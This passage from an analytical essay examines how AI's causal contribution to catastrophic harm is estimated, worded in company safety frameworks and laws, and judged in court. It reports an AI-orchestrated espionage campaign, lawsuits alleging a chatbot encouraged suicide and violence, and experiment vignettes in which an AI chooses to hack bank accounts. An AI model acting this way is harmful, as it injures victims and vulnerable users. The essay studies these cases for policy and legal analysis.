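Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological attacks and concluded that they could not justify a numerical threshold. Observations can correct a bad estimate of the number of cyberattack attempts, their success rate or their damage, but there are no observations of any of these for sophisticated modern biological attacks. The experts' estimates would be "structured expert priors" that nobody could check against outcomes.

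They also found no biological equivalent of the 32-step cyber test. They wanted one that current models had not already mastered, that several organisations had validated, and that covered the whole chain. Some tests met one or two of these conditions, but none met all three. No one has published estimates that cover every step, use a clear baseline, and are accepted by several companies. Experts also disagree about which steps have real alternatives, so even the structure of the calculation is uncertain.

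Stopping there was sensible because, in biology, guesses at the missing values would have determined the conclusion. Parts of the cyber calculation also relied on guesses, but its conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion a year held under large changes to the baseline and to defences.

### What experts expected

Another approach is to skip the steps and ask people for the final probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The generalists' results were similar to the experts' median forecasts:

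| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of experts on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to complete a difficult laboratory task | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on models and compulsory screening by suppliers | 0.4% |

Comparing the first two rows gives an excess fraction of (1.5 − 0.3)/1.5, or 80%. The survey doesn't support the claim that experts attributed 80% of the risk to AI.

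The 0.3% already includes whatever chance the experts gave to AI reaching that level, so it is not a forecast for a world without AI. If an expert put that chance at 10%, the two forecasts would imply a risk of 0.17% if AI did not reach that level, and an excess fraction of 89%. But if AI passes the test early, other technology is probably advancing quickly too. Part of the rise to 1.5% may reflect those other changes, which would make AI's own share smaller. Each row is also a median, so the ratio between two rows may differ from the ratio any individual expert had in mind.

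The last two rows show that acting on several components helps. The two safeguards together remove about nine tenths of the added risk, and one of them does not involve the model.

Most of the experts thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Parry and colleagues report that when the institute later surveyed a different group of 77 people for the laboratory trial, the median chance they gave of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. That is well below the 1.5% that the earlier forecasts would suggest, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Because the groups were different, we can't say that anyone changed their mind, but the result suggests that people respond more strongly to a capability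 when a survey asks them to imagine it than when it has arrived.

The trial's success rates were lower than the group's median forecasts, both with and without models. Superforecasters came closest, with median predictions of 8% without models and 16% with them, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%. Among the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

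So a surprising result about one step moved the final estimate only a little. The forecasters' answers about hypothetical future trials may explain why. Their median risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices with models succeeded in the trial, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. These figures nearly fit a formula of 0.2% plus 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point of success, which gives 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2%. On this reading, forecasters treated novices with models as one route to catastrophe and assigned a fixed 0.2% to all other routes, including accidents and experts. We can't tell from three medians whether anyone reasoned this way, but an explanation with separate routes fits the medians much better than a single chain of steps, in which five times the success at one step would mean five times the risk.

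### Harms that have never happened

The fact that a catastrophe has never happened is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly risk were 0.3%, the chance of getting through 50 years without one would be 86%. If the risk were five times as high, at 1.5%, the chance would still be 47%, so 50 years without a catastrophe would be little help in telling the two risks apart.

Even a small increase in the chance of a catastrophe matters because the harm is so large. Raising the annual chance of an event that kills at least 100,000 people from 0.3% to 1.5%, an increase of 1.2 percentage points, adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. A model that made a common crime far more frequent could add less expected harm.

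Extreme harms also tend to have heavy tails, meaning that a few very large events account for much of the total. If 999 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $10 billion, the average is about $11 million, but someone who had seen only the 999 would estimate the average at $1 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total in such cases, because their experts give a range for the average rather than for individual events. They recommend modelling the tail separately.

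The three terms may also rise together. If the attackers who get the most help are both more likely to succeed and able to do more damage, multiplying the average probability by the average harm gives too low an answer.

A calculated risk can also be tiny because the calculation is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) recommends allowing for this by separating the cases where the argument is sound from those where it is not:

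P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | unsound) × P(unsound)

Ten steps at 10% each give a probability of one in ten billion. But if there is a 1% chance that the modeller has missed an easier route, and that route would have a one in 1,000 chance of success, this alone adds a risk of one in 100,000, which is 100,000 times the calculated risk. Murray and colleagues note that such models normally include a term for unlisted routes, and that they set theirs to zero for simplicity. A long chain of improbable steps should therefore offer little reassurance unless there is good reason to think the list of routes is complete.

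### Multiplying guesses

Many people distrust these calculations because a figure like 0.81% looks like a measurement even when it is four guesses multiplied together. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that detailed models can give "a false sense of accuracy" when data are poor, and that most current models assume their parameters are independent, which "is rarely justified". Accounting for dependence is laborious, since five parameters have ten pairwise correlations to estimate and ten parameters have 45.

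Suppose each 30% in the four-step example could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a reasonable range around the product of 0.81% is about 0.2% to 3.2%. If the same experts are too optimistic or too pessimistic about every step, the range is 0.05% to 13%. The top of that wider range is 256 times the bottom, and a report that gives only the 0.81% figure omits this uncertainty.

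Splitting a risk into more steps can also bias the result. Someone who is reluctant to give any probability above 90% will assign a chance of only 35% to a chain of ten nearly certain steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which multiplies probabilities for a many-step argument about AI takeover, addresses this by restating the argument with fewer steps. It also describes its estimates as lower bounds, since a catastrophe could happen without all the steps.

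The modellers reply that people have to make decisions anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. A regulator who refuses to estimate a risk still has to allow or block a release, and so relies on an unwritten estimate. Murray and colleagues add that numbers are easier to prove wrong than words like "significantly". If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage that doesn't happen, the modellers know they have to revise something.

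That second argument works for cybercrime, which does damage every year, but much less well for a catastrophe that everyone hopes never to observe. Modellers can instead test parts of the chain. For example, Murray and colleagues want to register predictions of uplift studies' results in advance. This would test their estimates for individual steps, but not the links between steps.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions, reporting orders of magnitude, and checking which inputs change the answer. They note that two models can give different estimates of the total damage and still rank the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most. Comparing safeguards seems the best use of such models. In a single chain, halving the chance of success at step 1 halves the risk whether the other steps are at 30% or 3%, so the comparison can be right even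 when the estimated total is badly wrong. But if there is another way to complete step 1 that nobody has listed, the safeguard that ranks first may achieve very little.

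## How do safety frameworks and laws word the causal test?

Companies and legislators have to decide which AI models need safeguards even when nobody can reliably estimate the expected harm. They do this by setting thresholds, conditions that trigger extra duties when a model meets them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety policies of this kind, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Many thresholds depend on a causal verb such as "enable" or "contribute", and the choice of verb can decide whether a model that supplies one component of a harm needs safeguards.

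These frameworks and laws use four kinds of causal test. A model meets a necessity test only if the harm could not happen without it. It meets a probability test if it makes the harm more likely or raises the expected harm. It meets a contribution test if it gives people enough help, even if they might have succeeded anyway. A capability test depends only on what the model can do, regardless of what other people would have to supply.

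### From "uniquely" to "substantially"

Meta's 2025 framework used a necessity test. It set its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, a description of how someone could cause a catastrophe. A model did not uniquely enable the scenario if attackers could get the same help any other way.

Meta announced a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026). Under the new framework, a model is high-risk if deploying it "could substantially contribute to" any threat scenario, and Meta may then release it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. A model can reach the Critical level in two ways. One still uses the phrase "uniquely enable" and applies it to a risk that Meta can't mitigate in the planned deployment. The other requires only that continued development of the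 model contribute substantially to a scenario, so a model can now reach even the highest level without being necessary for any harm.

Meta still considers necessity when it chooses which catastrophes to cover. Like OpenAI, it requires an outcome to be "net new", so AI in general must be necessary for the outcome to occur at that scale or cost. Meta's own model only has to contribute to the outcome, so it can meet the test even if equivalent models exist elsewhere.

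Meta acknowledges that the path to a catastrophe involves "numerous external elements beyond the Frontier AI model itself". Its evaluators may consider whether attackers could pay for what they need and get restricted materials or laboratory facilities. They may also explore what a model could do together with other models.

Meta's policy is worded in terms of contribution, but for cyberattacks its evaluators mostly use capability test scores to decide what counts as a substantial contribution. They start with simple hacking challenges and give the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta concludes that the risk is moderate or lower. A stronger model goes on to harder tests, and it can be rated high-risk if, for example, it completes a realistic attack on a company-sized network without setting off any alerts.

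### Added harm

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a probability test. A model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks if it gives people with low to medium resources uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The cyber threshold uses the same phrase. Both thresholds use a world without generative AI as their baseline.

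This wording is close to the difference in expected harm that risk modellers calculate. The model doesn't have to be necessary for the harm, and a small increase in the chance of a very large harm can count. But the framework gives no figure for "severe".

Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then "the minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to cause it. This resembles Rothman's minimal set of component causes, except that it lists only the components that the model supplies. DeepMind's evaluators choose "reference scenarios" to represent the other causes, so the result depends on what those scenarios assume attackers already have.

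In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower level for attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". It also lets evaluators consider rival models when deciding whether a release is acceptable. Like OpenAI, it therefore has one baseline for the threshold and another for the safeguards.

### Helping people or replacing them

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) uses different causal tests for known and novel weapons. A model crosses the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make or obtain these weapons and use them. This is a contribution test, and Anthropic states no baseline for it.

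For novel weapons, the model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. With the model, a well-resourced team could do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The baseline for this comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

A model meets this test if it can supply, without human help, one of the causes that together produce the harm. That cause must be necessary, but a specialist could supply it too, so the model itself need not be necessary. A developer therefore can't point to the existence of specialists to argue that its model falls below the threshold.

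In February, Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) required only that a model could "significantly help" people to create novel weapons, but the potential damage had to be "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In May, Anthropic tightened the causal test and lowered the required harm to damage comparable to COVID-19's. Anthropic (2026) said that it made the revision "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the company regards this as a clarification, not a change of substance. But the wording does change which models qualify. A model that saved an expert team a year of work without replacing a specialist could have met the February causal test, but would probably fail the current one.

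Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research comes closest to using an attributable fraction. A model can cross it if AI progress doubles in speed and the doubling is plausibly "substantially attributable" to automation. Anthropic contrasts automation with other factors, such as more staff or more computing power, but these causes can overlap, as smoking and alcohol do. The test works if evaluators ask how fast progress would have been without the automation, but not if they first subtract the contribution of computing power and credit automation with the rest.

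Amazon's contribution test uses the term "material uplift". Gupta and colleagues measure this uplift against other public tools and require it to reach a minimum size. They also have a separate reliability criterion, which requires the model's help to lead to success across users at a given rate. A model could greatly improve the average plan and still fail that criterion if hardly anyone completed the attack.

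### What the model can do

OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks are mainly capability tests. A model reaches the High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical level if, without human intervention, it can either find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

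OpenAI placed its Astra model at the Critical level for what it could do "with the right tools and access". Such a test is simpler to apply because evaluators assume attackers have those tools instead of estimating how many do, but the result does not measure how much harm is likely.

Anterola and colleagues classify OpenAI's cyber levels as based on capability, with no stated counterfactual, and Google DeepMind's as based on outcomes and uplift. They point out that the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Their classification slightly oversimplifies the High level, which implies a counterfactual because a model can remove an "existing" bottleneck only if people face that bottleneck without it. Anthropic has no cyber threshold to compare. It left one undecided in an earlier policy and dropped the category in February.

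A capability test can also miss a model that makes people much more effective without replacing them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High cyber level on this ground, arguing that models could "massively boost humans" before they automate anything. OpenAI could reply that automation is only one example of how a model might remove a bottleneck, but both of its examples involve automation, and evaluators are likely to test for those.

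For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI instead requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, that "enables" novices to create known threats. "Assistance" suggests that the model only has to contribute, but "enables" could mean that novices who have the model need nothing else. The revision OpenAI announced in August may change this wording.

### The laws

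California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use contribution tests. Anterola and colleagues summarise them as covering risks of "materially contributing" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 requires the property damage to come from a single incident.

SB 53 does not cover the risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the general-purpose kind of model behind chatbots. The exclusion therefore applies if people could find the information in a public library, but not if they could get it only from other companies' foundation models, even equivalent ones.

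Another exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, but only if the model did not materially contribute. This exclusion removes very little, because such harm would not meet the main definition anyway, but it makes clear that a developer can't escape the law just because its model needed other programs.

Under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025, harm inflicted by a person counted as a result of the developer's activities only if three conditions were met. The activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer had to have been reasonably able to prevent or reduce the harm. In a deliberate attack, someone always acts after the developer, so this rule would have applied to most of the misuse that evaluators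 worry about. The first condition is mainly about causation, while the other two concern what the developer should have expected and done. After later amendments, the act's definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's.

The European Union's Code of Practice, which helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act, describes chemical, biological and cyber risks in terms of enabling attacks, including by significantly lowering the barriers for attackers or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. A model can lower a barrier that some people would have got over anyway, so the wording does not require the model to be necessary for the attack. The AI Act limits developers' duties on such risks to those specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models, which should exclude a danger that a search engine poses equally.

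Similar verbs can lead to different results because the texts require different amounts of harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as threats to human existence, and says it addresses the definition in California's SB 53 in separate documents. A model that materially contributed to an attack with 60 deaths could fall under SB 53 but under neither company's policy.

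### One model under every test

In this example, which uses invented figures, a harm has three necessary components, one of which is planning. Only 20% of novices succeed at planning when they use books, search engines and advice instead of AI, but 60% succeed with a new model. Of those who have a plan, 1% obtain both of the other components. If ten novices try each year and each success kills 1,000 people, the model raises expected deaths from 20 a year to 60.

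If the harm is of a kind that each text covers, a plain reading gives these results:

| Text | Causal words | Does the model meet the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | "uniquely enable" | No, because people can plan without it |
| Meta, 2026, High | "substantially contribute" | Probably, because it triples the number of successes |
| Google DeepMind | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | It adds harm, but 40 expected deaths a year may not be severe |
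| Anthropic, known weapons | "significantly help" | Probably |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | "functionally substitute" | Only if planning is the part that requires a leading specialist |
| Gupta and colleagues, for Amazon | "material uplift" | Yes, if a trial finds a large enough improvement in people's plans |
| OpenAI, biology, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables" | Only if "enables" assumes that novices can get the other components |
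| OpenAI, cyber, High | "removes existing bottlenecks" | Only if planning was a bottleneck to attacks on a larger scale |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | materially contribute | Probably, unless California's exclusion for public information applies |
| EU Code of Practice | significantly lower the barriers | Probably |

Whether California's exclusion applies would depend on what counts as "much the same form". If the model only repeats a plan from a library book, the exclusion should apply. If it assembles a plan from 50 scattered sources and answers a novice's questions about it, people can't find the same thing in a library, even if every fact in the plan is public. The gap between 20% and 60% suggests that this model does more than repeat what is in print.

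Now suppose people can get the planning help only from another company's AI model. Google DeepMind's threshold is unaffected because its baseline excludes generative AI, and OpenAI's 2021 biological baseline also predates such models. California's exclusion no longer applies. Amazon's result could change, because another company's chatbot is arguably a publicly available tool. However, Gupta and colleagues' examples are search engines, published literature and online forums.

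The results also change if nobody can obtain one of the other two components. The model then adds no expected harm, so it fails Google DeepMind's test. But it would still pass a test of planning ability, and a trial that measured only the quality of people's plans would still find uplift. Such tests can warn people before the missing component becomes available, and they can also lead to safeguards against a harm that nobody can yet cause.

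### Strict tests or loose ones?

The best argument for a strict test is that it avoids blaming a model for information that a library also provides. Almost any general-purpose tool contributes something to almost any project. If every contribution counted, a developer would have to restrict help that students and researchers need, even though attackers could find the same facts in a textbook. A necessity test prevents this. Outsiders can also check whether a model meets it, because one working alternative is enough to show that the model is not necessary.

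But in the example, four out of five novices fail to plan with the library. A necessity test leaves them out, so it gives the same result for a model that triples the number of deaths as for one that adds none. By the usual formula, two thirds of the successes among people with the model would not have happened without it.

Supporters of looser tests add that a strict test is almost never met when a harm has many causes and most of them have substitutes. Meeting it becomes even harder as models spread, because when two equivalent models are available, neither is necessary for the harm.

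Loose tests rely on words like "substantially", "significantly" and "materially", which specify no amount, and under a voluntary policy the company decides whether its own model meets them. Numbers can make the words more precise, as with Meta's 75% threshold and the minimum effect set by Gupta and colleagues. Outsiders can then check the result, but it only measures performance on a proxy task. Neither a 74% nor a 76% score would establish whether a model is safe or has contributed to harm.

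How strict a test should be also depends on what happens when a model meets it. Most of these thresholds trigger safeguards and further assessment, not a ban or a finding of blame. A loose test may flag a harmless model, which creates unnecessary work for the developer and means some users are wrongly refused, but people could die if a strict test misses a dangerous model. That favours a loose test for deciding when to assess a model further, provided the safeguards are proportionate. If meeting a loose threshold always triggered the heaviest safeguards, companies would have a strong reason to interpret "substantially" as "uniquely".

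California's combination of a loose verb and a specific exclusion answers the library argument better than a necessity test does. It excludes help that people can actually get in much the same form without AI, but still covers a model that makes scattered information far easier to use. Courts or regulators would have to distinguish between the two, but they would at least be comparing what people can get from the model with what they can get without it.

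## After a harm has occurred, can the model's part be established?

A model can raise the risk of a harm across a population without having caused a particular instance of it. In claims about toxic substances, courts distinguish general causation, which concerns whether a substance can cause a disease at all, from specific causation, which concerns whether it caused one claimant's illness. An uplift study bears mainly on general causation, but after an attack, victims and investigators want to know about specific causation.

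Suppose a model triples the share of people who succeed at a task, and one of its users succeeds. If we know nothing more about this person, there is at least a two-thirds chance that they would not have succeeded in the same time without the model. Usually we can find out more. A leukaemia caused by radiation looks like any other leukaemia, but the company that runs a chatbot may have a log of everything the chatbot told the user. The log records what help the person received, but it doesn't show what they would have done without that help.

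### More than double the risk

In most civil cases in the United States, the claimant has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the injury. When the main evidence is a study of other people, some courts have expressed this standard as a number. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, families claimed that a morning sickness drug had caused their children's birth defects. In 1995, a federal appeals court held that they had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. This reasoning treats the attributable fraction, (RR − 1) / RR, where RR is the risk ratio, as the probability of causation, the chance that the exposure caused a given case. The fraction is above 50% only if the risk ratio is above 2.

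Greenland and Robins objected to this kind of reasoning in 1988, in response to proposed legislation that would have paid full compensation only if the probability of causation exceeded 50%. The formula gives the excess fraction, but the probability that an exposure contributed to a randomly chosen case is the etiologic fraction. In their leukaemia example, the risk ratio is 24/18, or 1.33, which gives an excess fraction of 25%. All 24 claims would therefore fail, even if the radiation had harmed every patient by bringing the illness forward.

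Using death rates instead of risks does not solve the problem. In their example, an exposure halves everyone's lifetime, and the ratio of the death rates is exactly 2. A rule that requires *more* than a doubling would reject every claim, even though the exposure shortened every life.

*Estimability and estimation of excess and etiologic fractions* (Robins and Greenland, 1989) shows that estimating the etiologic fraction usually requires assumptions that the data cannot confirm, although researchers can set upper and lower bounds. In the leukaemia example, the fraction could be anything from 25% to 100%. The doubling rule therefore holds in only one direction. If the true risk ratio is above 2, the exposure contributed to more than half of the cases, because the etiologic fraction can't be smaller than the excess fraction. If the ratio is below 2, the exposure could still have contributed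 to half or more.

Defenders of the rule reply that courts need a standard they can apply. In *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court admitted that science and legal burdens of proof don't match precisely, but thought that requiring a doubling of risk struck a balance between the needs of the legal system and the limits of science. Without some minimum, anyone exposed could claim for a small increase in risk. If the radiation caused only six of the 24 leukaemias and had no effect on the rest, paying every patient would compensate 18 people it never harmed. The claimant also carries the burden of proof, and evidence that fits both 25% and 100% does not meet it.

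This is a reasonable argument about who should lose a case when the evidence can't settle it. It doesn't justify telling the 24 patients that radiation probably had nothing to do with their illness. The *Daubert* court itself accepted that a ratio below 2 might be enough when combined with other evidence about the claimant.

In the 1980s, Senator Orrin Hatch suggested instead paying every exposed patient the attributable fraction of full compensation. If full compensation were $1 million, the 24 patients would get $250,000 each, or $6 million in total. But if the radiation had harmed them all, they should have received $24 million. Greenland and Robins point out that paying in proportion leaves the same dilemma, because someone still has to choose which fraction to use.

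For AI, the result of the doubling rule would also depend heavily on which study a court used. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gave a pooled ratio of 1.42, which is below the threshold of 2, while Zhang's written tests gave a ratio of about 3.4. Either figure would apply to a particular attacker only if that attacker resembled the people tested.

### Tests for several contributors

The usual legal test is whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's conduct. It works badly when each of two causes was enough to produce the harm. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire that a railway had started merged with another fire and burned the claimant's property. If either fire alone would have destroyed the property, neither was a but-for cause, and under this test the claimant could recover nothing from anyone. The court instead allowed the claim if the railway's fire was a material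 or substantial element in the damage.

Many courts later adopted "substantial factor" as a general test. It gives a sensible answer about merged fires, but lawyers don't agree on how to tell what is substantial. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of tort law influence many US courts, abandoned the phrase in 2010, partly because it had caused confusion.

The NESS test is more exact. Under it, conduct is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the test in 1985, building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Each of the two fires passes because it was necessary to a sufficient set that leaves out the other. Rothman's model describes mechanisms that *could* produce a disease, but lawyers apply the NESS test to one past event, so every element of the set must have been present.

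The tests can give different answers about an AI model:

| How the attacker got a plan | But-for | Substantial factor | NESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model could provide one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model and a human adviser each provided a complete plan, and the attacker used both | No | Probably | Yes |
| The model provided the plan, but an adviser would have provided the same one that day if asked | No | Probably | Yes |
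| The attacker already had a plan and ignored what the model added | No | No | No |

In the third row, the adviser's plan does not affect the NESS test because nobody wrote it. In the fourth row, the attacker's reliance on the model is missing.

The NESS test can count very small contributions as causes. Wright imagined seven polluters who each release one unit of pollution when five units are enough to cause the injury. None of them is a but-for cause, but each is a necessary part of a group of five that is enough to cause the injury, so all seven contributed. By the same reasoning, if an attacker used seven chatbots when any five would have been enough, all seven contributed.

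Knowing who contributed to a harm doesn't settle how much each party should pay. Greenland and Robins give a formula that keeps the total from exceeding the victim's loss, but someone must still choose how to divide responsibility for cases that needed both exposures. They call this a legal problem rather than a scientific one. When they were writing, lung cancer victims who had smoked and worked with asbestos usually received full compensation from the party responsible for the asbestos. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) thinks existing US law can handle most claims against AI companies, but identifies a remaining gap in how to divide liability when many people build one system.

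### Spying and biological research

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimates that AI carried out 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. The group broke into a small number of the targets.

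The 80–90% is a share of labour. Choosing a target took little labour, but there would have been no break-in without one, so the people's attributable fraction was 100%. For the same share of labour, the AI's could be anywhere from zero to 100%, depending on what the group would have done without it. Suppose the group broke into four organisations, and its own hackers would otherwise have broken into three of them by the end of the year. The AI's excess fraction for that year would be 25%. If the group had no hackers to spare and would not have attempted any of the four, the excess fraction would be 100%.

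Anthropic has evidence that AI made a difference. It says the work would have taken a human team vast amounts of time, and that human hackers could not have matched the attack's speed. So AI probably brought some break-ins forward or let the group attack more targets at once. But Anthropic doesn't estimate how many break-ins would have happened anyway. It could see only the group's use of its own model, Claude, and it thinks other leading models are probably open to similar misuse. Removing Claude might therefore have changed much less than removing all AI.

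The NESS test is easier to apply here. If the attackers used Claude's work to break in, that work was part of what caused the break-in, even if they could have used something else instead.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". For cyberattacks, Anthropic's investigators look at speed, scale and depth. They can observe only attacks that used AI, so they rely on their judgement of what such attacks used to require. For example, they conclude that individuals ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is informed evidence of uplift, but it doesn't show which victims would have escaped harm without AI.

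The same report describes five cases in which Anthropic blocked scientists over research that could support biological weapons. None involves a known attack, and Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. In one case, Anthropic judged that Claude gave limited help, mostly clerical assistance with data analysis and study design. In another, Claude drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. That probably saved the scientist a lot of time, but scientists also write grant applications without AI, so the draft doesn't show that the research depended on Claude.

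Anthropic saw the cases as evidence that state actors of concern have significant research programmes with both civilian and military uses, not as evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) presents this conclusion alongside a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. Anthropic and the experts could both be right, since the experts judged a general risk and Anthropic judged particular projects.

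### Lawsuits over violence and suicide

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued in October. Their claims are unproven. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that because of OpenAI's carelessness and misrepresentations, mass shooters "have been aided and abetted" and vulnerable people "encouraged into suicide". The other eight states allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage users to harm themselves or others, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls and other protections for young users.

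The eight states suing OpenAI rely largely on consumer protection law, so a court could decide that the company misled people about ChatGPT's safety without deciding whether the chatbot caused any particular death. Cases may also end before a court decides anything. A settlement, for example, can compensate people without establishing what caused their injuries. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

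Private lawsuits raise the causal question more directly. One alleges that ChatGPT coached Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes OpenAI's reply that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it that his recurring suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it.

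This history is relevant, but it fits more than one explanation. An existing vulnerability could be part of the chatbot's causal complement (the other conditions it needed to cause the harm), so that both contributed. It could also mean that another set of causes, sufficient without the chatbot, was already nearly complete. The 100 referrals also don't show what effect the other messages had. The evidence lacks a comparison with what would have happened to the same person without a chatbot, or with one that responded differently. The comparison with a chatbot that responded differently matters more to a claim that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT more safely.

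Another dispute concerns a shooting at Florida State University in which two people died. Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026) reports that OpenAI says ChatGPT merely provided factual information. If the attacker could have found the same facts just as quickly elsewhere, ChatGPT's answers were probably not a but-for cause. They could still pass the NESS test if the attacker relied on them and the attack required that information. Establishing this would take the conversation itself, along with evidence of what the attacker already knew and how the attacker used the answers.

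OpenAI has other defences that don't depend on causation. In a private suit over the same shooting, it argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It could win on those grounds even if the chatbot contributed to the shooting. A claimant can also win an early ruling without proving causation. In April, a judge let a family's case against OpenAI proceed after rejecting an argument about their parallel suit in a state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

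Knowing that many users show signs of illness isn't enough to establish the model's part in it. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert calculates that this is 630,000 people. Some of them would have been ill without ChatGPT. To estimate how many, researchers would need to know how common these signs are among similar people who don't use it.

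### Whom people see as the cause

Jurors may have to decide such cases, and their intuitions about causes may not match any of the legal tests. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado report five online experiments on these intuitions. British and American participants read a story in which a person and an AI contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated how much each had caused the losses, from 0 to 100, and how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution.

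In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions:

| Version | Causal rating: human | Causal rating: AI | Likelihood of losses without the human | Likelihood of losses without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to hack accounts | 82 | 62 | 24 | 22 |
| The human tells the AI to make money, and it decides to hack accounts | 51 | 80 | 41 | 19 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the method | 48 | 78 | 48 | 29 |

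In the first version, participants judged that the losses would have been about as unlikely without the human as without the AI, but they rated the human 20 points higher as a cause. Their causal ratings therefore reflected more than but-for judgements. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people give more weight to whoever seems to have acted freely and with harmful intent.

The third experiment swapped the roles, so the AI instructed the human. When the AI told the human to hack accounts, participants still saw the human as the greater cause. When the AI asked only for money and the human chose hacking, participants gave the human a causal rating above 90 and the AI a rating below 30.

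The fourth experiment added a developer who had either ignored worrying safety tests or never run them. Participants judged the developer about equally causal in both cases. Mentioning the developer lowered their ratings of the user but had little effect on their ratings of the AI. In the fifth experiment, dividing the AI into a language model and a tool had a similar effect. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. Participants could have rated everyone highly, so the task did not require this fall.

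Whether a lawyer describes the system as one product or as several parts could therefore affect how much the user seems to have caused the harm. The experiments used one kind of crime and told participants exactly what everyone had done. Real jurors would hear disputed evidence and receive legal instructions, which might strengthen or weaken these effects.

### Calculating degrees of responsibility

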